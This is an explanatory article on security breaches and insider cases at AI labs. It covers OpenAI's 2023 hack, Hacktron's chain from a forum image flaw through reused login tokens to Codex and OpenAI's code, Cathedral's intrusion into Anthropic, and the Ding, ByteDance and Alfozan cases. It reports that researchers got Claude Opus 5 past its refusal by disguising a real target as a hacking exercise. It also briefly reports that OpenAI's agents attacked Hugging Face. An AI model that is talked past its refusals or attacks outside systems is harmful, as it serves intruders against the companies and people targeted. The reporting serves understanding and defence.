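When most of a company's staff can read its internal research, anyone who takes over one employee's account can read it too. OpenAI staff warned their managers about this risk before ChatGPT made the company famous. In 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messages.

### The 2023 break-in and the memo to board members

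OpenAI told its employees about the break-in but not the public, who learned of it from The New York Times in July 2024. According to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, which summarised the Times story, the hacker got into an employee forum and accessed internal secrets. Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* says OpenAI did not disclose the break-in publicly because the hacker had stolen no customer data. OpenAI also decided not to notify law enforcement, according to a passage a reader quoted on Slashdot.

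Breach-reporting laws mostly protect people whose personal data a company has lost. A private company that loses only research secrets may have no duty to tell anyone, so outsiders will probably learn of it only if someone tells a journalist.

Accounts differ on how much the hacker took. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) says the hacker took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, that were open to the whole company. These accounts can both be true if employees discussed GPT-4 in those channels, where a hacker with access to one ordinary account could have read about it.

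Later in 2023, the OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gave some board members a memo he had written, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Three people described the memo to Reuters, which reported no evidence that China had infiltrated OpenAI. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns were the reason.

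An intruder who reads internal chat can learn research secrets and who works on what. They can also find passwords and keys, which GitGuardian found that employees paste into chat. A security expert quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* warned that more sophisticated attackers may also plant back doors to keep control of an AI company's systems and perhaps shut them down later. Nobody has reported that the 2023 hacker planted back doors.

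### What staff told reporters

Several former employees were not surprised when OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room (see the next section). Five people told Reuters that since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, staff had been raising concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about the company's technology fairly easily. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

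One of their worries was OpenAI's monorepo, a shared repository that held most of the company's code. Many software companies use a monorepo so that engineers can reuse each other's work and update several programs together. At OpenAI, anyone who could read the code could also see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job, which is the opposite of least privilege.

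OpenAI's monorepo was so dense and complicated that some intruders may have struggled to find anything useful in it. AI agents can now search that much material, so the repository has become more exposed even if nobody at the company has changed its settings.

OpenAI also used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and some employees feared that a determined intruder could find crucial information there. Three of the five people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or closed computing environments, where researchers test new models. Researchers often modified the tools to suit their work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. METR lost its key in a similar way, through an application that a researcher had set up to make work easier.

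Limiting what each person can read reduces how much a thief can get from one account. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers, each with a 0.1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. By the same calculation as for leaked keys, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. If every engineer can read all 50 of the company's projects, a thief who takes over one account gets all 50. Limiting each engineer to five projects would reduce that to five, though the chance of a loss would still be about 63%.

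The stricter arrangement is less convenient, because engineers must ask for access whenever they want to look at a colleague's work. It also makes it harder for researchers to pick up ideas from other projects, an exchange that OpenAI's open culture was meant to encourage.

Some employees also raised concerns about how the company tested its models. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a September 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman that DT Next also published, describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures in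 response.

The Times saw some of these messages, so its account doesn't depend entirely on anonymous sources' memories. The paper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed in the story. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions. They said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved.

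### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, including their weights. It also said it has a strong approach to security under Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

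Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job". Another spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that OpenAI has internal channels for reporting safety issues and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported. He acknowledged that the company needed to move faster.

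Much of this is compatible with what the employees said, since they were mostly describing past practice and OpenAI was mostly describing what it does today. OpenAI's statement that it "now" reviews internal tools regularly fits the claim that it previously did not. But outsiders can't tell when the reviews began, how many people can read the restricted repositories, or how much sensitive work remains in the shared one.

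The two sides seem to disagree most about how valuable the monorepo is. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told The Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Mint, that it holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets. They did not think it contained the weights either, but a well-funded competitor might value the secrets more than the weights. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI has moved its most valuable methods to the restricted repositories.

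### How Hacktron reached OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small security company, gained access to OpenAI's monorepo from outside without stealing a password or tricking an employee. According to Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), they started with OpenAI's public help forum and moved through a series of systems that trusted one another too much.

The forum runs on Discourse, software that another company makes and hosts. Discourse used an open-source library to process some uploaded images, and a flaw in the library let an attacker run code on the forum's server by uploading a specially made image. The library's developers had corrected the flaw the previous year but had not labelled the change as a security fix. Hacktron thinks this may be why Debian, the operating system underneath Discourse, had not passed it on. OpenAI relied on Discourse to keep the forum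 safe, Discourse relied on Debian for updates, and Debian relied on the library's developers to point out which changes were urgent.

Visitors could log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts. After a login, a website usually keeps a token, a string of characters that proves who the visitor is, so that they don't have to enter a password on every page. Hacktron could get these tokens by taking over the forum's server. The tokens should have worked only on the forum, but they also gave access to the visitor's accounts on ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

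Hacktron stresses that this fault was in OpenAI's login system. A break-in at any other service that used the same login, including one run by another company, would have given the same access.

Some of the forum's users were OpenAI employees, and at least one had connected Codex to the company's code on GitHub. Engineers normally do this so that Codex can read the code and suggest changes. Hacktron could send Codex a request from the employee's account, and Codex would carry it out as though the employee had asked. Other accounts might have given Hacktron access to Slack or email in the same way.

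Nothing suggests that the employee broke a rule or was careless. Security training would not have helped, because the attack did not require the employee to click on anything. OpenAI could have stopped the attack by making forum tokens work only on the forum, or by requiring a fresh login before anyone could use Codex on internal code.

Hacktron began looking at the forum's image uploads on 23 July and reached the repository on 25 July. It reported the problem to OpenAI that morning. In the afternoon it took over the employee's account to show what damage an attacker could do, and then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report. It narrowed what forum tokens could do and cancelled the affected tokens and sessions. Hacktron says Discourse had a fix ready by Monday 27 July, while Discourse told the Journal it fixed the problem the day it heard about it.

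### What Hacktron read and what it spent

TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* says the GitHub connection gave the researchers full access to the repository. That describes what they might have been able to do, but Hacktron says it did not open any internal code. It asked Codex to propose adding the team's name to a documentation file as proof that it had been there, and nobody at OpenAI accepted the edit.

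Mint reported that OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata, or information about the files, in private repositories. This differs slightly from Hacktron's account, possibly because Codex had to read parts of the repository to prepare the edit and did not show them to the researchers. Neither account suggests that Hacktron copied the code.

The attack on OpenAI took an AI agent a few days and the researchers a few hours. It was part of a larger project that used the same image flaw to target Slack, Meta and others. The project took three people two months and less than $3,000 in AI model charges. *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, gives the $3,000 as the cost of breaking into OpenAI, but that attack can only have accounted for part of the sum, which also excludes the researchers' pay.

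On RAND's scale, this effort looks most like OC2, the class of professional opportunists. A developer at SL2 can probably stop most such attacks but not all, so one success doesn't show which level OpenAI had reached. Still, a team with modest resources got to code that reportedly contains some of the company's most useful methods.

The researchers were specialists, and they used a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 available only to qualified security practitioners. Over several sessions, Opus 4.8 failed to produce an attack that worked under realistic conditions. On the evening of 24 July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which succeeded within hours. Opus 5 refused to write an attack on a remote system, so the researchers made the target look like a hacking exercise.

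Trent (2026) argues in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did* that headlines about Claude distracted from ordinary failures in updating software and managing logins. He is right about the logins, which would have been a problem whatever tools the attackers used. His criticism about updates is too harsh, since nobody had marked the missing fix as urgent and OpenAI didn't run the server. AI also made the attackers noticeably faster. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security company Abundant Security, told the Journal that until last year only a few thousand people were expert at finding such flaws. Criminals can now buy illicit access to accounts like the one Hacktron used for as little as $800, according to the security company ThreatDown.

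Hacktron sent thousands of images to the companies it tested, and their image software repeatedly crashed. Hacktron knows of only one company, Shopify, that noticed. OpenAI seems to have learned of the break-in from Hacktron's report.

### The dispute over the bounty

OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500, but said that the payment was only for the fault in OpenAI's own login system and that its bug bounty programme explicitly excluded testing the forum. In a Slack channel the two companies shared, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove their point, according to messages seen by Frenkel and colleagues. He later apologised.

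OpenAI had reasons to object, since the researchers had taken over another company's server and entered an employee's account after reporting the problem. But if they had stayed within the programme's scope, they would not have shown that a flaw in the forum could lead to OpenAI's code. Microsoft's rule against opening suspicious storage links has the same drawback. A company needs such limits to protect its data, but attackers will ignore them, so its own staff have to test whatever outsiders are forbidden to.

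Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In September, they reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a device that an attacker had already compromised. Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, said the report made little progress until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, who responded quickly. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low.

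Hacktron had messaged friends at OpenAI as well as using the official channel. A researcher who knows nobody there might wait much longer for a reply. Such a wait would discourage the people OpenAI wants to hear from, and some of them could sell what they find to someone else.

### How Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems

Three months after Hacktron's attack, Anthropic confirmed that it had also been broken into. Cathedral Systems, a security start-up a few months old, had been testing Anthropic's defences through the company's bug bounty programme. The Washington Post reported the results on 26 October, citing a draft of Cathedral's report. Inc. Russia, which summarised the story, says Cathedral had told Anthropic about its findings in early October.

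According to Anthropic, Cathedral's researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break into software that Anthropic had made. They then turned to the commercial software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. Not counting the failed attempts, Cathedral's AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways through it into Anthropic's internal systems.

The two companies describe the result differently.

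| | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents reached | Meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models | A "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, containing contact details for some customers and partners and basic account records |
| How the testers behaved | They kept their access to data to a minimum, as is usual in the industry. | They broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything they had done. |
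| Why it matters | Flaws in ordinary business software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. | Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. |

Anthropic said that Cathedral did not reach its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic did not confirm the kinds of information Cathedral listed. Cathedral's claim about salaries and job offers is plausible, because human resources systems usually contain that information. The Slack messages would matter more to a competitor, but their contents are still unknown. If employees discussed unreleased methods in channels that a sales tool could read, Anthropic had a problem like the one OpenAI's staff described.

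Neither company has named the software or explained the flaws. Cathedral says it reported the flaws to the software makers so they could fix them. Withholding the details is sensible, but it means outsiders can't trace the route step by step, as they can with Hacktron's. For instance, they can't tell whether Anthropic had given the software more access than it needed.

Anthropic appears to have done better than OpenAI at noticing the intrusion. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a statement from the company: "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." Anthropic also said it shut off Cathedral's access the same day, which could mean the day its monitoring flagged the activity or the day it received the report. In either case, Cathedral had already reached internal systems.

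Anthropic took the affected services offline until their makers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. It also told federal officials, and said it had no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had exploited the flaws. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, credited Anthropic for its monitoring and quick response but said someone independent should verify that the routes are closed.

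Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings at the Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found something serious. He also thought that connecting outside software to internal systems is a major problem for every company and that Anthropic could have handled it much better.

Infobae compares a modern AI laboratory to two companies. One builds models and guards them closely, while the other pays salaries, sells subscriptions and chats on Slack, using the same tools as any other business. Infobae argues that intruders get in through the second because securing its sales software takes engineers' time away from the next model. This describes what happened at Anthropic well. It fits OpenAI less well, because Hacktron started in a public forum but reached the repository where engineers keep their code.

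### Who benefits from the reports

Hacktron and Cathedral both sell the kind of testing that their reports suggest is needed. Hacktron's blog carries its write-up of the OpenAI attack alongside posts promoting its AI code reviewer and a $350 security test. OpenAI confirmed the main facts, but Hacktron had an incentive to choose a famous target and describe the attack dramatically.

Cathedral has more at stake. It has raised $160 million, investors value it at $1.4 billion, and three federal agencies have hired it. Its founders came from the Department of Government Efficiency and include Marko Elez, whose leaked key gave access to dozens of xAI models in 2025. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration, which is also a Cathedral customer, told the Post that if such a young company could get in, China might not be far behind. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since it was preparing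 to go public and would not want investors to think its research was exposed.

A week after the Post's story, OpenAI announced that it would work with Cathedral on its own security. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, said OpenAI was "setting an important example", according to TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. Cathedral now has a business relationship with Anthropic's main competitor, which is a reason to be cautious about any future comparison Cathedral makes between the two companies. The relationship doesn't undermine Cathedral's earlier findings, some of which Anthropic has confirmed.

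### OpenAI's security changes since August 2026

OpenAI had started making changes before the partnership. After Hacktron's break-in and the attack on Hugging Face, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. One of Reuters' sources said Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, reassigned them in August. According to Mint, Brockman recalled telling them, "Sorry, all your projects are on hold." He said they found and fixed a number of serious problems.

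Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Partners With Cathedral to Boost AI-Powered Cyber Defences* calls them *product* engineers, who build what customers use. Brockman said "production" engineers, who usually keep a company's systems running, and his term is probably correct. OpenAI hasn't said how many there were or how long they stayed. The engineers used Codex to investigate reported flaws, reproduce them in isolated environments and prepare fixes for review.

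In *The Defender's Window*, a post on his website, Brockman describes how OpenAI now uses its models for defence. The models sort through almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person sees them, and in some cases they can trigger a limited response automatically. People still make the most consequential decisions.

The models also search OpenAI's systems for routes an attacker could take, including accounts with too many permissions and places where one system mistakenly trusts another. Such a search might have found the forum tokens, but it might also have missed them, because the forum was on another company's servers and the models would have had to look at how the two companies' systems worked together.

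Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) also lists more traditional measures, such as isolating networks, installing updates and controlling access, which do more to limit what an intruder can reach after getting in. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". This was a change for a company whose employees had complained that speed always came first.

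On 2 November, OpenAI announced its next security sprint, a short period of concentrated work. Reuters says the announcement came after it asked OpenAI for comment on the employees' warnings. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences, and will check whether the fixes work. OpenAI also plans to publish what it learned from the earlier sprint, according to India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws*.

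OpenAI is also raising its rewards for outside researchers. Its statement, reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, says payments for critical findings will more than quadruple and exceptional findings can earn up to $172,000, including bonuses. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI*, published in March 2025, had already announced an increase in the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000. The top reward has therefore risen by at most 72% since then, so the quadrupling must apply to more ordinary critical findings.

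Four times Hacktron's payment would be $26,000, although OpenAI has not said whether it would have counted that report as critical. A competitor or foreign government might pay far more for access to the same repository. But a bounty doesn't have to match that price, because most researchers would rather be paid legally and publish their work. They also need to know that the company will read their report and won't treat them as attackers, which a larger reward does not guarantee.

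OpenAI has a commercial reason to present AI as the answer, because it sells access to the models it recommends for defence. It has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to organisations that protect essential services. Codex may well help OpenAI's engineers find flaws faster, but that would not change how much an ordinary employee account can read. OpenAI has not said how many of its staff can still open the monorepo.

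## Employees accused or convicted of taking or damaging lab work

Some people need access to a company's most valuable files to do their work, so they can do harm without breaking in, even if the company limits what each account can open. A jury has convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has accused a former intern of sabotage, and US prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with secretly recording conversations.

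### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software that helped graphics processors in its data centres run efficiently, and gave him access to confidential details of how the data centres worked. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded this material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The material described Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A rival could have used it to build better machines for training models, but would not have obtained a finished model from it.

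Counts of what he took vary. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500 files, and a year later prosecutors alleged more than 1,000. The department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, gives more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026) puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The 105 may refer to documents, since 105 pages would be hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's figure of more than 2,000.

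Google had software that monitored data leaving its network. Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Prosecutors say this helped him avoid immediate detection, but they do not explain why. Monitoring software often recognises a protected file by its name or a label, and a new PDF made from notes may have neither. Google logged the uploads, and its investigators found them 19 months after the first one, when they searched Ding's network history.

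They searched because of two later discoveries. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, or that he had founded and was running a company in Shanghai, Zhisuan. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, which would be after he signed the statement.

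Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It then cut off his access and went through his history. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance on three days when Ding was in China. Google had an alarm for accounts that log in from one place while their owner's badge opens a door in another, but prosecutors do not say whether it went off. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

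In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of the material, and that nobody had shown he put it to commercial use. Prosecutors said Google restricted the secrets to people whose jobs involved them.

On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts against Ding. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft counts stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". At the sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen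 effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, although the standard range was zero to six months. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network. Some news reports still describe him as convicted of stealing on China's behalf, which has been wrong since August.

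### The ByteDance intern and the difficulty of noticing sabotage

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern at ByteDance had disrupted model training on thousands of processors and cost the company more than $10 million. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training for a research project. It called the reported losses greatly exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models.

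In a notice to staff that November, ByteDance said the intern had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. It sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Chinese press reports said he denied responsibility. He does not appear to have published a detailed reply, so the public record consists mostly of ByteDance's accusation.

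Anonymous GitHub users, apparently people who had worked with him, also accused him of altering the team's copy of PyTorch, stopping other people's experiments at random and hiding code in saved models. They said he attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and changed his code in response to their ideas. Nobody has verified these claims, but the method is technically plausible, since model files in the old pickle format can carry code.

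Large training runs often fail without sabotage. Meta's engineers reported in their 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that 54 days of training on about 16,000 processors had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours. A saboteur who secretly stopped the run once a day would have raised the total by about 13%, and a tired team might well have blamed the hardware.

Sabotage that lets the run finish is even harder to spot. Suppose someone makes a small change to the code so that the training data is no longer shuffled. The run finishes on schedule, but the model is slightly worse than the researchers hoped. Because they do not know how good it should have been, they may blame their idea and abandon it. Monitoring might catch a thief moving data out of the company, but a saboteur only has to edit code, which is a research engineer's ordinary work.

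A team that suspects tampering can restore a trusted copy of the code and repeat part of the run. Repeating all of it would double the cost. The results may differ slightly even if nobody has interfered, because processors do not always add numbers in the same order. A small act of sabotage could therefore pass as ordinary variation. Recording every change to shared code and having a second person approve it costs less, but researchers who try dozens of changes a day would find that slow.

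### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Most public information about the case comes from prosecutors and OpenAI.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recording device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that somebody had put it there about two days earlier. Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune that a team that searches its offices for listening devices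 had found it during a sweep.

OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had advanced encryption and a way to send data that would evade monitoring. The board was a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, according to The National's *Prosecutors call Saudi suspect and ex-OpenAI worker Abdulrahman Alfozan 'an ongoing danger'* (2026). Hobbyists can buy this thumb-sized board cheaply online, so any sophistication was probably in the software.

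The room had no camera. Prosecutors say that cameras elsewhere in the office recorded Alfozan near it about six times in September, though he was not authorized to use the room. They also allege that he used his wife's account to ask a chatbot how to build such a device and encrypt its recordings, and that he used an internal OpenAI tool to look up meeting rooms and where the company's leaders met. According to The Indian Express, a court filing says he also searched for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

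OpenAI then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors say that it recorded Alfozan entering on 5 October and checking behind the television, and that he left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the building at about the same time. OpenAI says that before his arrest it restricted his access to systems and parts of the office, placed him on leave and took back his equipment. Forlini calls the 5 October visit a continued breakdown in security. That may be unfair, because the public timeline does not show whether the restrictions had begun by then, and OpenAI was coordinating his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

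OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the arrested employee had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The statement does not cover what executives said in the room, where they discussed product plans and dealings with governments. An overheard remark can also reveal a research idea.

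Prosecutors opposing bail relied heavily on Alfozan's connections with Saudi Arabia. They said a member of the royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project and had written that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Alfozan answered "100", a common way of agreeing. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he was applying for US citizenship and had an interview booked for 6 November. Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military officer had paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country after the arrest. The defence answered that the officer is married into her family and that she left because of a visa problem, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*.

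Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody in October but ordered his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November. According to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*, Tse remarked that the case at that point involved "no spy story". A week earlier, prosecutors had acknowledged that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. But at the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material for his work, so having it does not prove theft. One of Alfozan's lawyers predicted that most or all of the government's concerns would "prove illusory".

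The next day, the government asked the court to revoke his release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Judge Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, has set this trial for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

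### What brought each case to light

| Case | Legal status | What revealed it | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft, espionage counts overturned, appeal under way | An alert about a later upload, then news of his start-up | 19 months from the first upload |
| Intern, ByteDance | Accused by the company, which sued him | Not explained publicly | Two months at most, by ByteDance's dates |
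| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged, pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial | A physical search of the room | About two days |

OpenAI's search did not depend on suspecting anyone, so staff would have found the device no matter who had left it there. OpenAI says it then used its own models to understand the device and identify who planted it. It has not published how the models did this, and no court has yet tested its conclusion.

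Google had logged every upload, and by 8 December it knew that Ding had copied files to a personal account. If it had searched the rest of his history that day instead of three weeks later, it would probably have found the earlier uploads before he downloaded the files to his own computer.

### The argument for screening staff

Access controls cannot stop employees from stealing material they need for their work, so some security specialists want AI companies to vet hires more closely. Aschenbrenner, who had written the memo to OpenAI's board members, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that leading laboratories would need security clearances and extreme vetting. He also said in an interview that year that someone in OpenAI's personnel department had told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage.

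Governments recruit people inside technology companies. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, in a case about spying for Saudi officials who wanted to identify critics. Prosecutors also accused a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, of helping the officials, but he had already left the country. A state can offer money, appeal to patriotism, or threaten relatives who live under its control. Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Supporters of screening argue that a company would be reckless to ignore such pressure when its secrets are worth billions, and that governments already vet people for secret work.

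Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal. Abouammo was an American citizen. Ding became a permanent US resident in 2021, and Alfozan received his green card in 2020, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. American export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens when a company shares controlled technology with its staff, so they would not have kept Ding or Alfozan away from it.

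Screening Ding when Google hired him would also have come too early. He had worked there for three years before he began copying files, and a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered him a job a few weeks later.

Innocent people would greatly outnumber guilty ones in any large group that a company singled out. Suppose that a hypothetical company has 800 foreign-born employees, two of whom are planning a theft. Barring all 800 from sensitive work would penalise 399 innocent people for each would-be thief. Interviewing them instead would be less drastic, but if the interviewers wrongly suspected 5% of the innocent employees, they would suspect about 40 innocent people and find at most two would-be thieves.

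### What the China Initiative cost

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and secret links between American researchers and the Chinese state. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a count of 77 cases against more than 140 people. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law used against Ding. Many of the others concerned academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or posts. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but some cases were still open.

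Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said his review had found no bias in individual decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. The department could still prosecute this kind of theft without the programme. Two years later, Olsen was among the officials who announced Ding's arrest in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade*.

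*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. It found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. These percentages could be too high, because scientists who were already worried may have been more likely to answer. The study also found that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving. The pandemic and better pay in China probably contributed, and it is hard to say how many would have stayed without the China Initiative.

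American AI research would have trouble replacing researchers educated in China. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked where leading AI researchers studied and worked, found that 38% of those at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than the 37% who had earned it in the United States. If a policy drove away a tenth of the Chinese graduates, the country would lose almost 4% of its leading AI researchers.

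Such a policy could also cause the loss it is meant to prevent, because people who leave take what they know with them. In 1950 the US government accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist and took away his security clearance. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme. A company that pushes out a researcher for having relatives in Beijing may likewise give a competitor years of experience without the researcher stealing anything.

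An employer's background check is a much milder step than the prosecutions brought under the China Initiative. A company can check references and past employers without frightening anyone, provided it does so for all candidates. US law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, although some government work has its own rules on who may take part.

### Controls that apply to everyone

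Most of the warning signs in these cases were actual or alleged conduct that a company can watch for in all its staff. Google could have blocked uploads from work laptops to personal storage accounts, whatever the file looked like, though a few employees would have been annoyed at having to ask for an exception. It could also have routinely searched an employee's full history after the first unexplained upload, before accepting a signed promise that the files were gone.

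Ding's outside jobs were easier to discover than his uploads. Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer, and Ding presented his own start-up at a conference. A company can ask everyone with access to its most valuable work to declare outside jobs and investments each year, and check a sample of the answers against public company registers. The declaration should cover start-ups in California as well as Shanghai, since either could use stolen secrets.

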